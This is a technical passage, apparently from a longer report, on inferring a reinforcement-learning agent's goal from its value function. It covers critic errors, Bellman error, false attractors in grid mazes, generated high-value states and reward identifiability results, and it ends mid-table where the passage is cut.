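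Gleave later addressed part of this problem in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022). His method groups all the reward functions that specify the same objective and displays the one that is easiest to understand. For the corridor with the strange peak in cell 2, this method could replace the reward of 2 for leaving that cell and the penalty of 1.8 for entering it with a single reward of 1 in cell 5. This makes the reward much easier to read, but the choice reflects what people find simple, and every other reward function in the group fits the agent's behaviour equally well.

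## How errors in a learned value function change the inferred goal

Reading peaks and inverting the Bellman equation can both mislead an observer who has exact values, and a trained critic supplies only estimates. Its approximation error in a state is

Δ(s) = V̂(s) − V^π(s)

where V̂ is the critic's estimate and V^π is the true value of the agent's policy. An error too small to matter in training can move a peak or create a reward that was never there. How much harm it does depends partly on its size, but also on how it changes from one state to the next.

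### Where the errors come from

Some of the error comes from a lack of data. If the agent's returns from a state (the discounted rewards it actually collects) have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average over 4 visits is typically off by 0.25, and an average over 10,000 visits by 0.005. A competent agent spends most of its time on a few good paths, so its critic has little data about the rest of the environment.

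Most critics also learn from their own estimates, which is called bootstrapping. With γ = 0.99, an estimate that is 1 too high makes the training target for the state before it 0.99 too high. The error passes back along the path and is still 0.366 a hundred steps earlier. The targets also change during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a loop in which the policy determines the data, the data determine the targets, the targets change the network, and the network changes the policy. Many algorithms calculate the targets from a copy of the network that they update only occasionally. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this slows the targets' drift but doesn't eliminate it.

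Sometimes the estimates never settle. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and gives one state a value of w and the next state a value of 2w. All rewards are 0, so the correct weight is 0. Training on the step between the two states moves w towards 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, which is further from 0. If the data contain this step but few of the steps that follow it, w grows without limit. Sutton and Barto named the combination behind this failure the deadly triad: bootstrapping, function approximation (estimating values with shared parameters rather than a separate entry for each state) and off-policy learning (using data from a policy other than the one whose values the critic estimates). *Learning to Play* (2026) credits Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with showing in 1997 that Q-values can diverge when off-policy learning uses nonlinear approximators such as neural networks. Deep Q-learning combines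 all three. PPO trains its critic on recent data from the current policy, which largely removes the off-policy part.

Q-learning also tends to overestimate values because its targets use the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. Suppose four actions are all worth 0.5, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the four estimates is then about 0.60 on average. If every later step involved a similar choice, bootstrapping would accumulate these excesses to about 10 at γ = 0.99. Double Q-learning reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another.

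Overestimation is greatest where the estimates are noisiest and where many actions are about equally good, so it can produce a false peak in a part of the environment that the agent hardly knows. If it were the same everywhere, it wouldn't matter much to someone looking for peaks.

Finally, a network may be too small, or its input may contain too little information, to give different values to states whose true values differ. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a correction for a trained critic that can remove systematic errors shared by all states with the same predicted value, but it can't give those states different values. For example, if two states are worth 0.2 and 0.8 and the critic gives both of them 0.5, the prediction is right on average, so the correction leaves it unchanged and an observer would still see two equal values.

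### How small an error can move a peak

In a maze with a single goal, suppose a cell d steps from the goal has a value of γ^d. At γ = 0.99, a cell 100 steps away has a value of 0.366, and its neighbour 101 steps away has a value of 0.362. The gap is about 0.0037, so errors of 0.002 in opposite directions can give the farther cell the higher value.

Changing the discount factor wouldn't help. The gap between neighbours is (1 − γ)γ^d, which is largest when γ = d/(d + 1). For d = 100, that is 0.990, so 0.99 is almost the best choice for telling these two cells apart. With γ = 0.9, the gap would be less than 0.000003.

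More data reduces the error, but slowly. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, the agent would have to visit each cell about 150,000 times to bring the typical error in the estimated difference between their values down to half the gap. A network needs fewer visits because it also learns about each cell from similar ones, but this sharing introduces other errors.

An observer may still be able to find the correct region. Values fall by almost 0.1 over the first ten steps from the goal, so someone using a critic with errors of about 0.05 could pick the correct corner of the maze but the wrong cell within it. Whether this is good enough depends on what else is in the region. In CoinRun, the coin and the end wall were next to each other, so finding the region would not show which one was the goal.

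### What inversion does to an error

Inverting the Bellman equation subtracts the discounted value of the next state from the value of the current one, so it also subtracts their errors. The recovered reward is wrong by

Δ(s) − γ E[Δ(s′)]

where the average is over the next states that the policy leads to. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. Values can then be as high as 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, and a critic that is never off by more than 1 is accurate to within 1% of the range. But if its error is +1 in one state and −1 in the next, the recovered reward is wrong by 1 + 0.99 = 1.99, nearly twice the whole range of the rewards.

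If the error is the same in every state, almost all of it cancels. A constant error c changes each recovered reward by c − 0.99c = 0.01c, so even an error of 10 changes it by only 0.1. An error that varies slowly also has little effect. If the error grows evenly from 0 to 10 over a path of 1,000 states, the reward error stays between −0.01 and 0.09.

Peaks and recovered rewards are therefore sensitive to different errors. An error that drifts by 10 across the environment could easily move the highest peak to the wrong end, but inverting the value function would remove most of that error. Small errors that change sign at every step might preserve the value function's broad shape but still ruin the recovered reward.

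Errors are especially likely to change quickly around a reward, where the true value jumps. Suppose the agent gets its only reward, of 1, from an object on the third step of a path, so that the exact values along the path are about 0.98, 0.99, 1, 0 and 0. A critic that smooths out the drop might give 0.98, 0.85, 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Inversion then turns the single reward of 1 into rewards of about 0.14, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.30 on four successive steps. An observer would conclude that the agent is rewarded both for approaching the object and for walking away from it.

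If an error Δ depends only on the state, and the observer assigns the recovered rewards to steps, the extra reward for a step from s to s′ is Δ(s) − γΔ(s′). This is potential shaping with −Δ as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. The error therefore doesn't matter for predicting what the agent will do under the same dynamics, but it can mislead an observer who reads each reward as a like or dislike. Errors that differ between actions in the same state are not potential shaping, and they can change which action looks best.

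Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with an unknown of exactly this form in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, which recovers rewards from recordings of an expert. They train a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into expert-like actions in small steps, and use it to estimate how Q changes with the action. This doesn't determine the overall level of Q in a state, because adding the same number to every action's Q-value leaves the differences between actions unchanged. If the errors in these levels vary between states, the subtraction carries that variation into the reward, so they estimate an offset for each state before they invert. They report that the rewards they recover in maze and robot-arm tasks match or improve on those from earlier methods. This is encouraging, but their Q-values come from an expert's demonstrations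 rather than from an agent's own critic.

### Why a small Bellman error is little comfort

An observer who can't measure the value error might check instead how well the critic satisfies the Bellman equation. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides:

V̂(s) − (R(s) + γ E[V̂(s′)])

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that the Bellman error is a poor substitute for the value error Δ. The Bellman error equals Δ(s) − γ E[Δ(s′)], as does the reward error after inversion, so value errors in the same direction cancel here too. If every value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 1. If the values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low, the average size of the Bellman error is also about 1. If an observer knows only that the Bellman error has an average size of 1 over the situations the policy encounters, the average size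 of the value error could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

Missing data makes this worse. A critic that satisfies the Bellman equation exactly in every state the policy can reach must have the right values in those states. But Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the data lacks even one relevant step, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the equation everywhere else.

In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the data include the steps from cell 1 to cell 4 and an episode that started in cell 5, but not the step from cell 4 to cell 5. A critic could give the five cells values of 7.29, 8.1, 9, 10 and 1. Its Bellman error is 0 on all the recorded data, but its highest value is in cell 4, whose true value is 0.9. Inverting these values gives the correct reward of 0 in cells 1 to 3, but a false reward of 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 9.1 in cell 4. The inferred reward is wrong only in cell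 4, the one cell where the data don't include the next step.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robots when they compared ways of estimating the value functions of fully trained agents. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the values of both the current and the next state to reduce the Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation adjusts only the current state's value and holds the next state's fixed. The table gives their results for Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, with value error shown as a fraction of the average true value. In the noisy data, half the actions were random.

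| Method and data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation, data from the agent itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, data from the agent itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Residual minimisation, noisy data | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation, noisy data | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, the method with by far the smaller Bellman error had over six times the value error of the other method. Bellman error failed as a way to compare value functions trained by different methods. Among value functions trained by the same method, however, it correlated strongly with value error when the data came from the agent itself.

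When an observer inverts the values, the Bellman error is also the reward error, so the more accurate value function in the last row would give rewards that are typically off by about √484 = 22, while the less accurate one would give rewards off by only about 0.26. A critic that is good for finding peaks may therefore be bad for recovering rewards, and vice versa. The Reacher agents described earlier, whose recovered dynamics were accurate although their Q-values were rough, might be another example of errors cancelling, since Letcher and colleagues also solved the Bellman equation rather than comparing distant values. But a small Bellman error on recorded data only means that the observer will recover the training rewards for those steps, which anyone able to calculate the error already has.

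Even the Bellman error is hard to measure when outcomes are random. Suppose a step without reward leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. The correct value before the step is 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, but the temporal-difference error is always 0.495 or −0.495, so its mean square is 0.245. A perfect critic therefore appears to have a large error. To separate the critic's error from chance, the observer needs at least two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state. A simulator can provide them, but a recording of a single run usually can't. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this the double-sampling problem and notes that recorded data can't solve it without further assumptions.

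Later work repeats the warning and tries to identify when the Bellman error is reliable. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) lists cancellation and incomplete data among the known reasons for caution, along with an earlier finding that the error can mislead unless the data match the states that the best policy visits. *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) bounds the value error using the Bellman error multiplied by a factor for the mismatch between the data and the states of interest. An observer investigating an unknown goal often cares about states far from the data, where that factor is large.

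### False attractors in an 8 × 8 grid

A learned value function can have large errors even in a small environment. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained small networks on an open 8 × 8 grid to estimate V(s, g), the value of cell s when the goal is cell g. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal. After training, the agent always moved to the available cell with the highest estimated value. Dash trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each one on every combination of start and goal, with at most 16 steps per attempt. On average, they reached the goal in 44% of attempts, ranging from 26% for the worst agent to 67% for the best.

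To find out why they failed, Dash fixed the goal and drew an arrow from each cell to the cell the agent would go to next. Every cell has exactly one arrow, so following the arrows always ends either at a cell that points to itself or in a loop. Dash calls these attractors, and the cells that lead to an attractor are its basin. The goal should be the only attractor. In 50.8% of the 1,280 combinations of agent and goal, a single false attractor drew in at least half the cells and more cells than the goal did. The goal drew in at least three quarters of the cells in only 34.1% of combinations. One agent reached the goal from every start when the goal was in cell (3, 4), but failed from most starts when the goal was in cell (4, 3).

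Each false attractor contains a false peak. In a loop, the agent moves from the highest-valued cell to its best available neighbour, which is also in the loop and so can't have a higher value. No other neighbour can have a higher value either, so the cell is a local maximum. A cell where the agent stays put by walking into the edge of the grid is also a local maximum. An observer who looked for local maxima would therefore find at least one false candidate for every false attractor.

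Dash found a simple sign of failure in "local goal support", the fraction of the goal's neighbours from which the agent steps into the goal. If this is 0, the agent can never reach the goal from anywhere else. Dash predicted that the agent would reach a goal from fewer than a quarter of starts whenever the goal's local support was 0.5 or less. Of the goals this rule flagged, 92.1% did fail in this way (precision), and the rule flagged 92.9% of all the goals that failed (recall).

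High support didn't guarantee that the agent reached the goal. In 34 combinations, all four neighbours led into the goal, but the agent still reached it from fewer than three quarters of starts (59% on average). The values were correct next to the goal but wrong further away.

All these measurements rely on knowing the goal. Without it, an observer would see a set of attractors and have to decide which one, if any, the agent was meant to reach. Choosing the attractor with the largest basin would give the wrong answer in at least 50.8% of combinations. Local support wouldn't identify the goal either, because a false attractor can have strong support from its neighbours. Watching the agent wouldn't help much, since it does go to the false attractor and stay there or circle around it. The observer would need some other reason to treat the false attractor as a mistake rather than the goal.

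The study probably overstates how bad a well-trained critic would be. Each agent trained for only 500 episodes, although there are 4,032 combinations of start and goal. The training, as Dash describes it, also never sets a target for the goal cell's value, because no episode starts there and any episode that reaches it ends there. Whether the agent takes the last step therefore depends on how the network extrapolates from other cells, which could explain some of the failures of local support. Bootstrapping was not the main problem, since agents that learned from complete observed returns did worse, reaching the goal in 8% to 35% of attempts.

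### Searching for high-value states when nobody can list them

Dash could check every cell, but an Atari game has far too many possible screens for that, so an observer has to search for those with high values. Searching makes errors matter more, because the state with the highest estimate is often one that the critic overrates.

Suppose a million states have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest error will be about 0.24. If all million states have a true value of 0.8, the highest estimate will be about 1.04, which is above a goal valued at exactly 1. For a thousand states, the largest error would be about 0.16, so the problem grows slowly with the number of states searched.

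Treating the errors as independent is a simplification. A network tends to make similar errors in similar states, so a million screens from one game contain far fewer than a million independent errors. But errors on unfamiliar inputs can be much larger than 0.05, and an observer who searches by gradient ascent, gradually changing an image to raise its value, is not limited to screens the game can produce.

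Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019) ran into this problem in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* when they tried to generate images that an agent rates very highly or very poorly. Optimising the pixels directly produced what they call fooling examples, which get an extreme output from the network but look nothing like the game. Smoothing and regularising the images in the usual ways didn't fix this.

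They solved it by searching among the outputs of an image generator. For each game, they trained the generator on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play, to compress each frame into a short code and then reconstruct it. The training had three aims:

- The reconstruction should resemble the original, especially in the parts of the image that most affect the agent's choices. Without this weighting, the generator tended to leave out the ball in Pong, which covers only a few pixels.
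- The agent's outputs should be the same for the reconstruction as for the original.
- The codes should follow a simple bell-shaped distribution, so that it is easy to sample new ones.

To find high-value states, Rupprecht and colleagues adjusted the code to raise the agent's lowest Q-value, so that the agent rated every action highly. To find low-value states, they lowered the highest Q-value. A penalty kept the codes close to the training distribution. They applied the method to 50 Atari games and a driving simulator. Most of the generated driving scenes differed substantially from the closest training image.

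The generator was tested by having agents play from reconstructed frames. In Pong, the agent scored 14, the same as with the real frames, compared with −8 for a standard generator. In Q\*bert, the agent's score dropped from 64 with the real frames to 31 with the reconstructed ones. The generator can therefore lose details that matter for play, and an observer who relied on it might miss a goal that depends on them.

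Searching for states with high values could easily mislead an observer about an agent's goal. Rupprecht and colleagues looked for weaknesses in an agent that plays the submarine game Seaquest by generating images that raised the Q-value of individual actions. Many of the images showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. A naive observer might infer from these overrated states that the agent wants to run out of oxygen. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that it had not learned how important it is to surface, and when they watched it play, suffocation was its main cause of death.

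Realistic images don't remove the selection problem. The generator rules out nonsensical images, but the critic can still overvalue an ordinary-looking screen, and the second training aim is to preserve the agent's reactions, including the wrong ones. The generator also learns only from what the agent encountered, so it is unlikely to produce a goal state that the agent has never reached. Editing real scenes, as in the work on Crafter, is more cautious because it keeps most of each image familiar to the critic, but it can test only the edits that the researchers think of.

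The states that a search fails to find can also be informative. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully. The low-value images they generated contained cars and traffic lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person. When they then put the agent among pedestrians who looked at their phones and ignored the traffic, it ran them over. During training, its rewards had never depended on whether it avoided people or ignored them.

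### When the values are right but two goals agreed in training

Better estimates can't solve the problem in the driving example. In CoinRun, an agent trying to get the coin and one trying to reach the wall would have behaved identically in training. A perfect critic would therefore give both the same value in every state of every training level, and an observer couldn't use those values to tell the goals apart.

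*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a few unusual levels may not settle which goal an agent has learned. It calls the goal the developers intended the true goal and the alternative the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best achievable return on the true goal by more than an amount C.

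Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, and let all returns lie between 0 and 1. Training is rarely perfect, so suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. By the theorem, if α ≤ ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment and whose average return on the true goal there is more than βC below the best.

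A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If one training level in 1,000 is distinguishing, this loss is at most 0.001, which is within a tolerance of ε = 0.01. But if 90% of the levels after deployment are distinguishing and C = 0.5, the policy loses more than 0.45 on average.

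The theorem concerns policies rather than critics, and it shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. But similar arithmetic applies to values. Suppose two agents have the same values at the start of 999 out of 1,000 levels, and differ by at most 1 at the start of the remaining level. The average difference is then at most 0.001. An observer using a critic with a typical error of 0.05 could not detect this difference by comparing averages over the training levels, and would have to know which level to look at.

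They could also build new levels in which the two goals conflict. But the critic was trained on few or no such levels, so its estimates are least reliable in the states that could distinguish between the goals. In CoinRun, the actor's behavior did not match the critic's estimates in these levels.

### Checks that expose error

The most direct way to check a critic for errors is to run the agent from many states and compare the critic's estimates with the returns the agent collects. Computing those returns requires the training rewards, so the check tests whether the critic predicts those rewards well, not whether they are the agent's goal. Still, a critic that fails the check is a poor basis for inferring the agent's goal.

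Noise in the returns limits what the comparison shows. The average squared difference between estimates and returns equals the average squared value error plus the variance of the returns around their true expectation. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect critic has a score of 0.25. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) restates a result of Sutton and Barto that features and rewards alone generally don't reveal the size of the value error, but that the same function minimises both the value error and the error against returns. An observer can say that a critic with a score of 0.26 is better than one with a score of 0.29, but not how far either is from the true values. If a simulator can restart from the same state many times, averaging the returns removes most of the noise and gives the value error for that state.

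The observer should include rare states and proposed peaks in this test, because a critic that is accurate on the agent's usual path may be very wrong elsewhere. In the corridor with the missing step, a single run from cell 4 would return 0.9, showing that the value of 10 is wrong.

A second check is to train several critics on the same policy from different random starting weights. Where they disagree, at least one is wrong. This needs no new runs, so it works even on generated images from which the agent can't start a run. It also helps with the selection problem if the observer finds a peak with one critic and evaluates it with another, because the second critic's error didn't influence the selection. If the two critics' errors were independent, the excess of 0.24 would disappear on average, for the same reason that double Q-learning reduces overestimation.

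Agreement between critics is weaker evidence than disagreement, because critics with the same training data and design can make the same mistakes. If the coin was always beside the wall in training, all of them might assign high value to the wall. Comparing them would reveal errors caused by random initialisation but not those caused by the training levels.

The observer can also retrain the whole agent with different seeds and see whether the inferred goal stays the same. One run isn't enough. Two of Dash's agents had nearly equal success rates during training, 41% and 39%, but afterward they reached the goal in 26% and 67% of attempts. A peak that appears in only one of 20 agents probably reflects that training run more than the task. When comparing recovered rewards, the observer should first allow for potential-based shaping, because two agents with the same goal can have critics whose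 errors differ by state, which makes their recovered rewards look very different.

If the inferred goal does vary between seeds, the critics may have different errors, or the agents may have different goals, as in the work on colour and shape, where the preference depended on which colour channel an agent happened to use. Retraining can't show which explanation applies to the agent being studied, because that agent has only one seed. To find out, the observer has to test what that agent does.

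## Choosing structural assumptions about the goal

Several goals can be consistent with even a perfect critic, so an observer has to rule some of them out before examining the critic's values. A structural assumption restricts the form the goal may take, for example to a single cell or a weighted sum of known features. A wrong assumption can make the observer confident in the wrong goal, so the first question is whether the observer needs one at all.

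### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows an agent's policy and environment perfectly. They divide the agent into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. All of the agent's skill, bias and error belongs to the planner. An agent that always steps right in the corridor could then be any of these:

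- a competent planner with a reward of 1 in cell 5;
- a planner that does as badly as possible, with a reward of −1 in cell 5;
- a planner that steps right whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 everywhere;
- a planner that looks only one step ahead, with a reward of 1 for every step right.

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner always maps the reward function to the policy, such as one that outputs that policy whatever the reward. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a no-free-lunch result.

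*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes two milder ambiguities. One comes from rescaling the reward and is harmless. The other comes from watching an agent in only one environment, and an observer can deal with it by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. But more environments don't help when the planner is unknown. If someone moved the goal, an agent that tries to avoid it and always fails would chase it through every new maze exactly as a competent agent trying to reach it would.

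Preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the goal. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Any program that outputs the true pair can also produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair like the third or fourth on the list, so these pairs are never much longer than the true one. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a short addition, so simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

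Mindermann and Armstrong argue that for humans, the true pair of planner and reward is much longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify people's biases in detail. It would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is qualitative, and it may not apply to an artificial agent with a simple planner. Even then, a preference for simplicity would at best leave the true pair nearly tied with the degenerate ones. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about the reward or the planner, which observation can't supply.

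Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar point with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. An observer with unlimited computing power has a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano thinks this problem remains wide open. More data can't solve it, because the table already predicts the person perfectly. To infer a goal, the observer also needs a model of the person's mistakes, to decide which behaviour serves the goal and which to discard. He accepts that a simple error model is good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another. A small maze is also a narrow domain, which may be why the difficulty is easy to miss there.

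### What the value function adds

Both arguments concern observers who see only behaviour. Someone with access to an agent's value function has more to go on, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much more under favourable conditions. They consider an agent that maximises reward plus λ times the randomness of its choices. If the observer knows the dynamics, γ and λ, then for any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function V, exactly one reward function produces both:

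r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

With five states and two actions in each, specifying a reward for every state and action takes ten numbers. The policy provides five independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the state values provide the other five. Behaviour doesn't determine the values, so an accurate critic would provide the five missing numbers.

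This is a strong reply to the claim that goals are hopelessly ambiguous, but it takes the planner as given. It assumes that the agent is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and that the critic reports the values of that same agent. If either can fail in an unknown way, the no-free-lunch argument returns. An observer can pick any reward function R, calculate its true values V_R under the agent's policy, and attribute the rest of the critic's output to error:

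V̂(s) = V_R(s) + Δ(s)

If Δ can be anything, R can be too, which is why a table of values couldn't show whether a false attractor was a mistake or the agent's goal.

We also can't tell from the values alone that they are predictions. A value-based agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. We can describe it as a far-sighted agent that forecasts rewards, or as a short-sighted agent with γ = 0 whose immediate reward for each action is the Q-value itself. The second description is Mindermann and Armstrong's one-step planner again, and it fits every choice the agent makes. It even fits better than the first when someone adds a wall to the maze, because a network that has stopped learning keeps using its old Q-values.

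The training code supports the first description, because it shows that training adjusted the numbers to predict discounted rewards. No such evidence exists for Christiano's table of human behaviour. An observer of a trained agent often knows the algorithm, the discount factor and the environments, and can estimate the critic's accuracy by comparing its predictions with the agent's returns. This puts the observer in a better position than someone studying a human, and lets them defend a limit on the size of Δ. The limit alone isn't sufficient, because a separate reward for every state still fits any values with no error. The observer must also restrict the form of the reward, and there are several ways to do that.

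### A list of candidate goals

The simplest restriction is to assume that the agent is pursuing exactly one goal from a known list. Research on goal recognition, which infers an agent's goal from a sequence of observations, usually makes this assumption. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) describes one such system, DRACO. For each candidate goal, DRACO trains an actor and a critic in a simulator, with a reward that grows as the agent gets closer to that goal. It then measures how far the observed actions are from those each actor would take, and converts the distances into probabilities with Bayes' rule. The actors don't need to be optimal, because DRACO can identify the goal as long as the agent acts more like that goal's actor than like any other.

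In grid mazes with two or three candidate goals, DRACO identified the goal perfectly when given at least half of the agent's steps. In a maze with lava and three candidate goals, its precision and recall both fell to 0.6 when it was given only 10% of the steps. It also did well with a simulated robot arm, where positions and movements are continuous.

DRACO trains a critic for every candidate but uses the actors to compare candidates, because an actor's actions are easier to compare with the observations than a critic's values are. Nageris and colleagues also define a critic-based score for when the observer sees only states. They add up each candidate's values along the path and favour the candidate with the highest total. Their reported experiments use the action-based measures, and the corridor suggests a reason to prefer them.

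Suppose an agent on its way to cell 5 walks through cells 2, 3 and 4. If the target is cell 5, the values of those cells are 0.729, 0.81 and 0.9, for a total of about 2.44. If the target is cell 3, they are 0.9, 1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.8. Choosing the target with the higher total would therefore pick cell 3, even though the agent walked straight through it. The agent's actions rule out cell 3, because no agent heading there would continue to cell 4 after reaching it.

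Listing the candidate goals removes nearly all the ambiguity about the reward, including its size and any shaping, because the observer writes out each candidate in full. But each candidate needs a new training run, and the true goal may not be on the list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so one candidate will look likely even if all of them are wrong. For the agent in CoinRun, a sensible list would have been "get the coin" and "reach the end wall". The actor walked through the wall and kept going, so its goal was neither of these.

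### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer who doesn't want to list possible goals can instead restrict what the reward depends on. If the reward depends only on the current state, two agents can no longer have identical Q-values but opposite preferences about slipping, as they could in the slippery floor example. The restriction also rules out real possibilities, such as an agent that dislikes stepping left but doesn't dislike the cells it reaches that way.

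Inverting the Bellman equation then gives a unique answer if the values are correct. If the critic is missing or unreliable, the same assumption sometimes makes it possible to infer the reward without it. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which such a reward can be recovered from a noisy policy alone, up to an added constant, generalising earlier results by Kim and others (2021) and Fu and others (2018).

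In a deterministic environment with two actions, we can check the condition by drawing a line, for each state, between the two states that its actions lead to. If the lines connect all the states, the policy identifies the reward. Suppose the corridor has a wall at each end and the episode never stops. The lines join cells 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 3 and 5, and 4 and 5. They connect all five cells, so an observer with a perfect record of the noisy policy can find the reward.

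The condition fails on a circular track of four cells where the agent can step either way. From cells 1 and 3 it can reach cells 2 and 4 in one step, and from cells 2 and 4 it can reach cells 1 and 3. The lines therefore join 2 with 4 and 1 with 3, but nothing joins the two pairs. Because the agent must alternate between odd and even cells, it can't act on a preference for odd ones. Adding a third action, staying put, would let it act on that preference and so reveal it.

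Another approach is to watch agents that share a reward but differ in their discount factors or environments. Cao and colleagues prove that two known discount factors, or two sufficiently different environments, can be enough to identify the reward up to a constant, even if it depends on the action. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that an observer can run. Each agent's value function adds one unknown per state, and each state-action pair gives one equation, because both agents must have the same reward there. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This is one less than the number of unknowns because the constant remains undetermined.

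If only the discount factor differs, this reduces to the condition for finding a state-only reward from one agent, so two discount factors would be enough in the corridor with walls but not on the circular track. A second environment may not help on the track either. If the floor becomes slippery and the agent sometimes goes the wrong way, it still switches between odd and even cells on every step. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potential shaping to explain such failures: if one potential in the first environment and another in the second lead to the same altered reward, neither agent's behaviour can rule that reward out.

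These results depend on knowing the dynamics and discount factors accurately. Small errors in the estimated dynamics can make the matrix appear to have full rank when the true one doesn't. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried many combinations of discount factors in several test domains and found that a reward could fit all the experts only with the true ones. But in a toy domain with only two experts, every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted perfectly, so a perfect fit could not identify the true pair. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

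Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable, however many agents the observer watches, if the state includes an exogenous variable. Such a variable, like the weather or a stock price, evolves independently of the agent's actions and of everything else in the state. A value function can reveal preferences about it. When value included the current reward, the agent that liked sunny days had a higher value in sun than in rain, though this preference could never have shown up in its actions.

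The larger difficulty for someone investigating one trained agent is that the theorems assume each agent is optimal in its own environment, apart from deliberate randomness. A trained agent moved to a new maze may not be optimal there. Its developers could retrain it in the new maze, but they would have to provide a reward, and the retrained agent would be better evidence about that reward than about the original agent's goal. The approach suits agents that make a new plan in each environment and have accurate knowledge of it.

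An observer may not need the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which any reward that fits two experts produces an optimal policy in a third environment. This weaker result would be enough to predict what a competent agent will do there.

### Rewards built from known features

A state-only reward still has as many unknowns as there are states, which is far too many in a video game. A common alternative is to describe each state by a few features, such as whether there is a coin in it, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

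R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w_d f_d(s)

The value function then has the same form. If ψ_k(s) is the expected discounted amount of feature k that the agent encounters from s onwards, then V(s) = w₁ψ₁(s) + … + w_d ψ_d(s). An observer who can run the agent can estimate each ψ_k by counting features along its path, then find the weights by ordinary regression. With 10 features and 10,000 states, there are 1,000 times as many equations as unknowns, so many of the critic's errors should average out. The weights are also much easier to interpret than a separate reward for every state.

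Rolland and colleagues prove an identifiability result for this form with two experts. The result requires, among other conditions, that the features be linearly independent, meaning that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The coin and the right-hand end of the corridor violate this condition if the coin is always in cell 5, because both features are then 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. Both features therefore have the same ψ, and the values determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 1. The weights could be 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 5 and −4.

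The other weakness is that someone has to choose the features. If the agent cares about something that isn't among them, the regression will assign its effect to whichever features tend to occur with it.

Brown and Young offer the best evidence that a feature-based form can describe real trained agents. Their object scores predicted agents' choices in about 90% of held-out pairs. The scores alone don't show that the agents' preferences were built from features, because two objects that share a feature, such as a red cross and a red ring, could have had unrelated scores.

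A separate test of the feature-based form used a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. In this model, an object's value depends on ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. The model predicts these numbers from the agent's training history alone. Roughly, each stage of training raises the value of that stage's goal object to a fixed level while changing the numbers as little as possible.

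A small example shows what follows from this rule. Suppose the fixed level is 2, all the numbers start at 0, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 1 each. A second stage then trains the agent on a black cross, which already has a value of 1 because of its shape. The missing 1 is split equally between the two features:

| Feature | After the red cross | After the black cross | If the agent had trained only on the black cross |
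|---|---|---|---|
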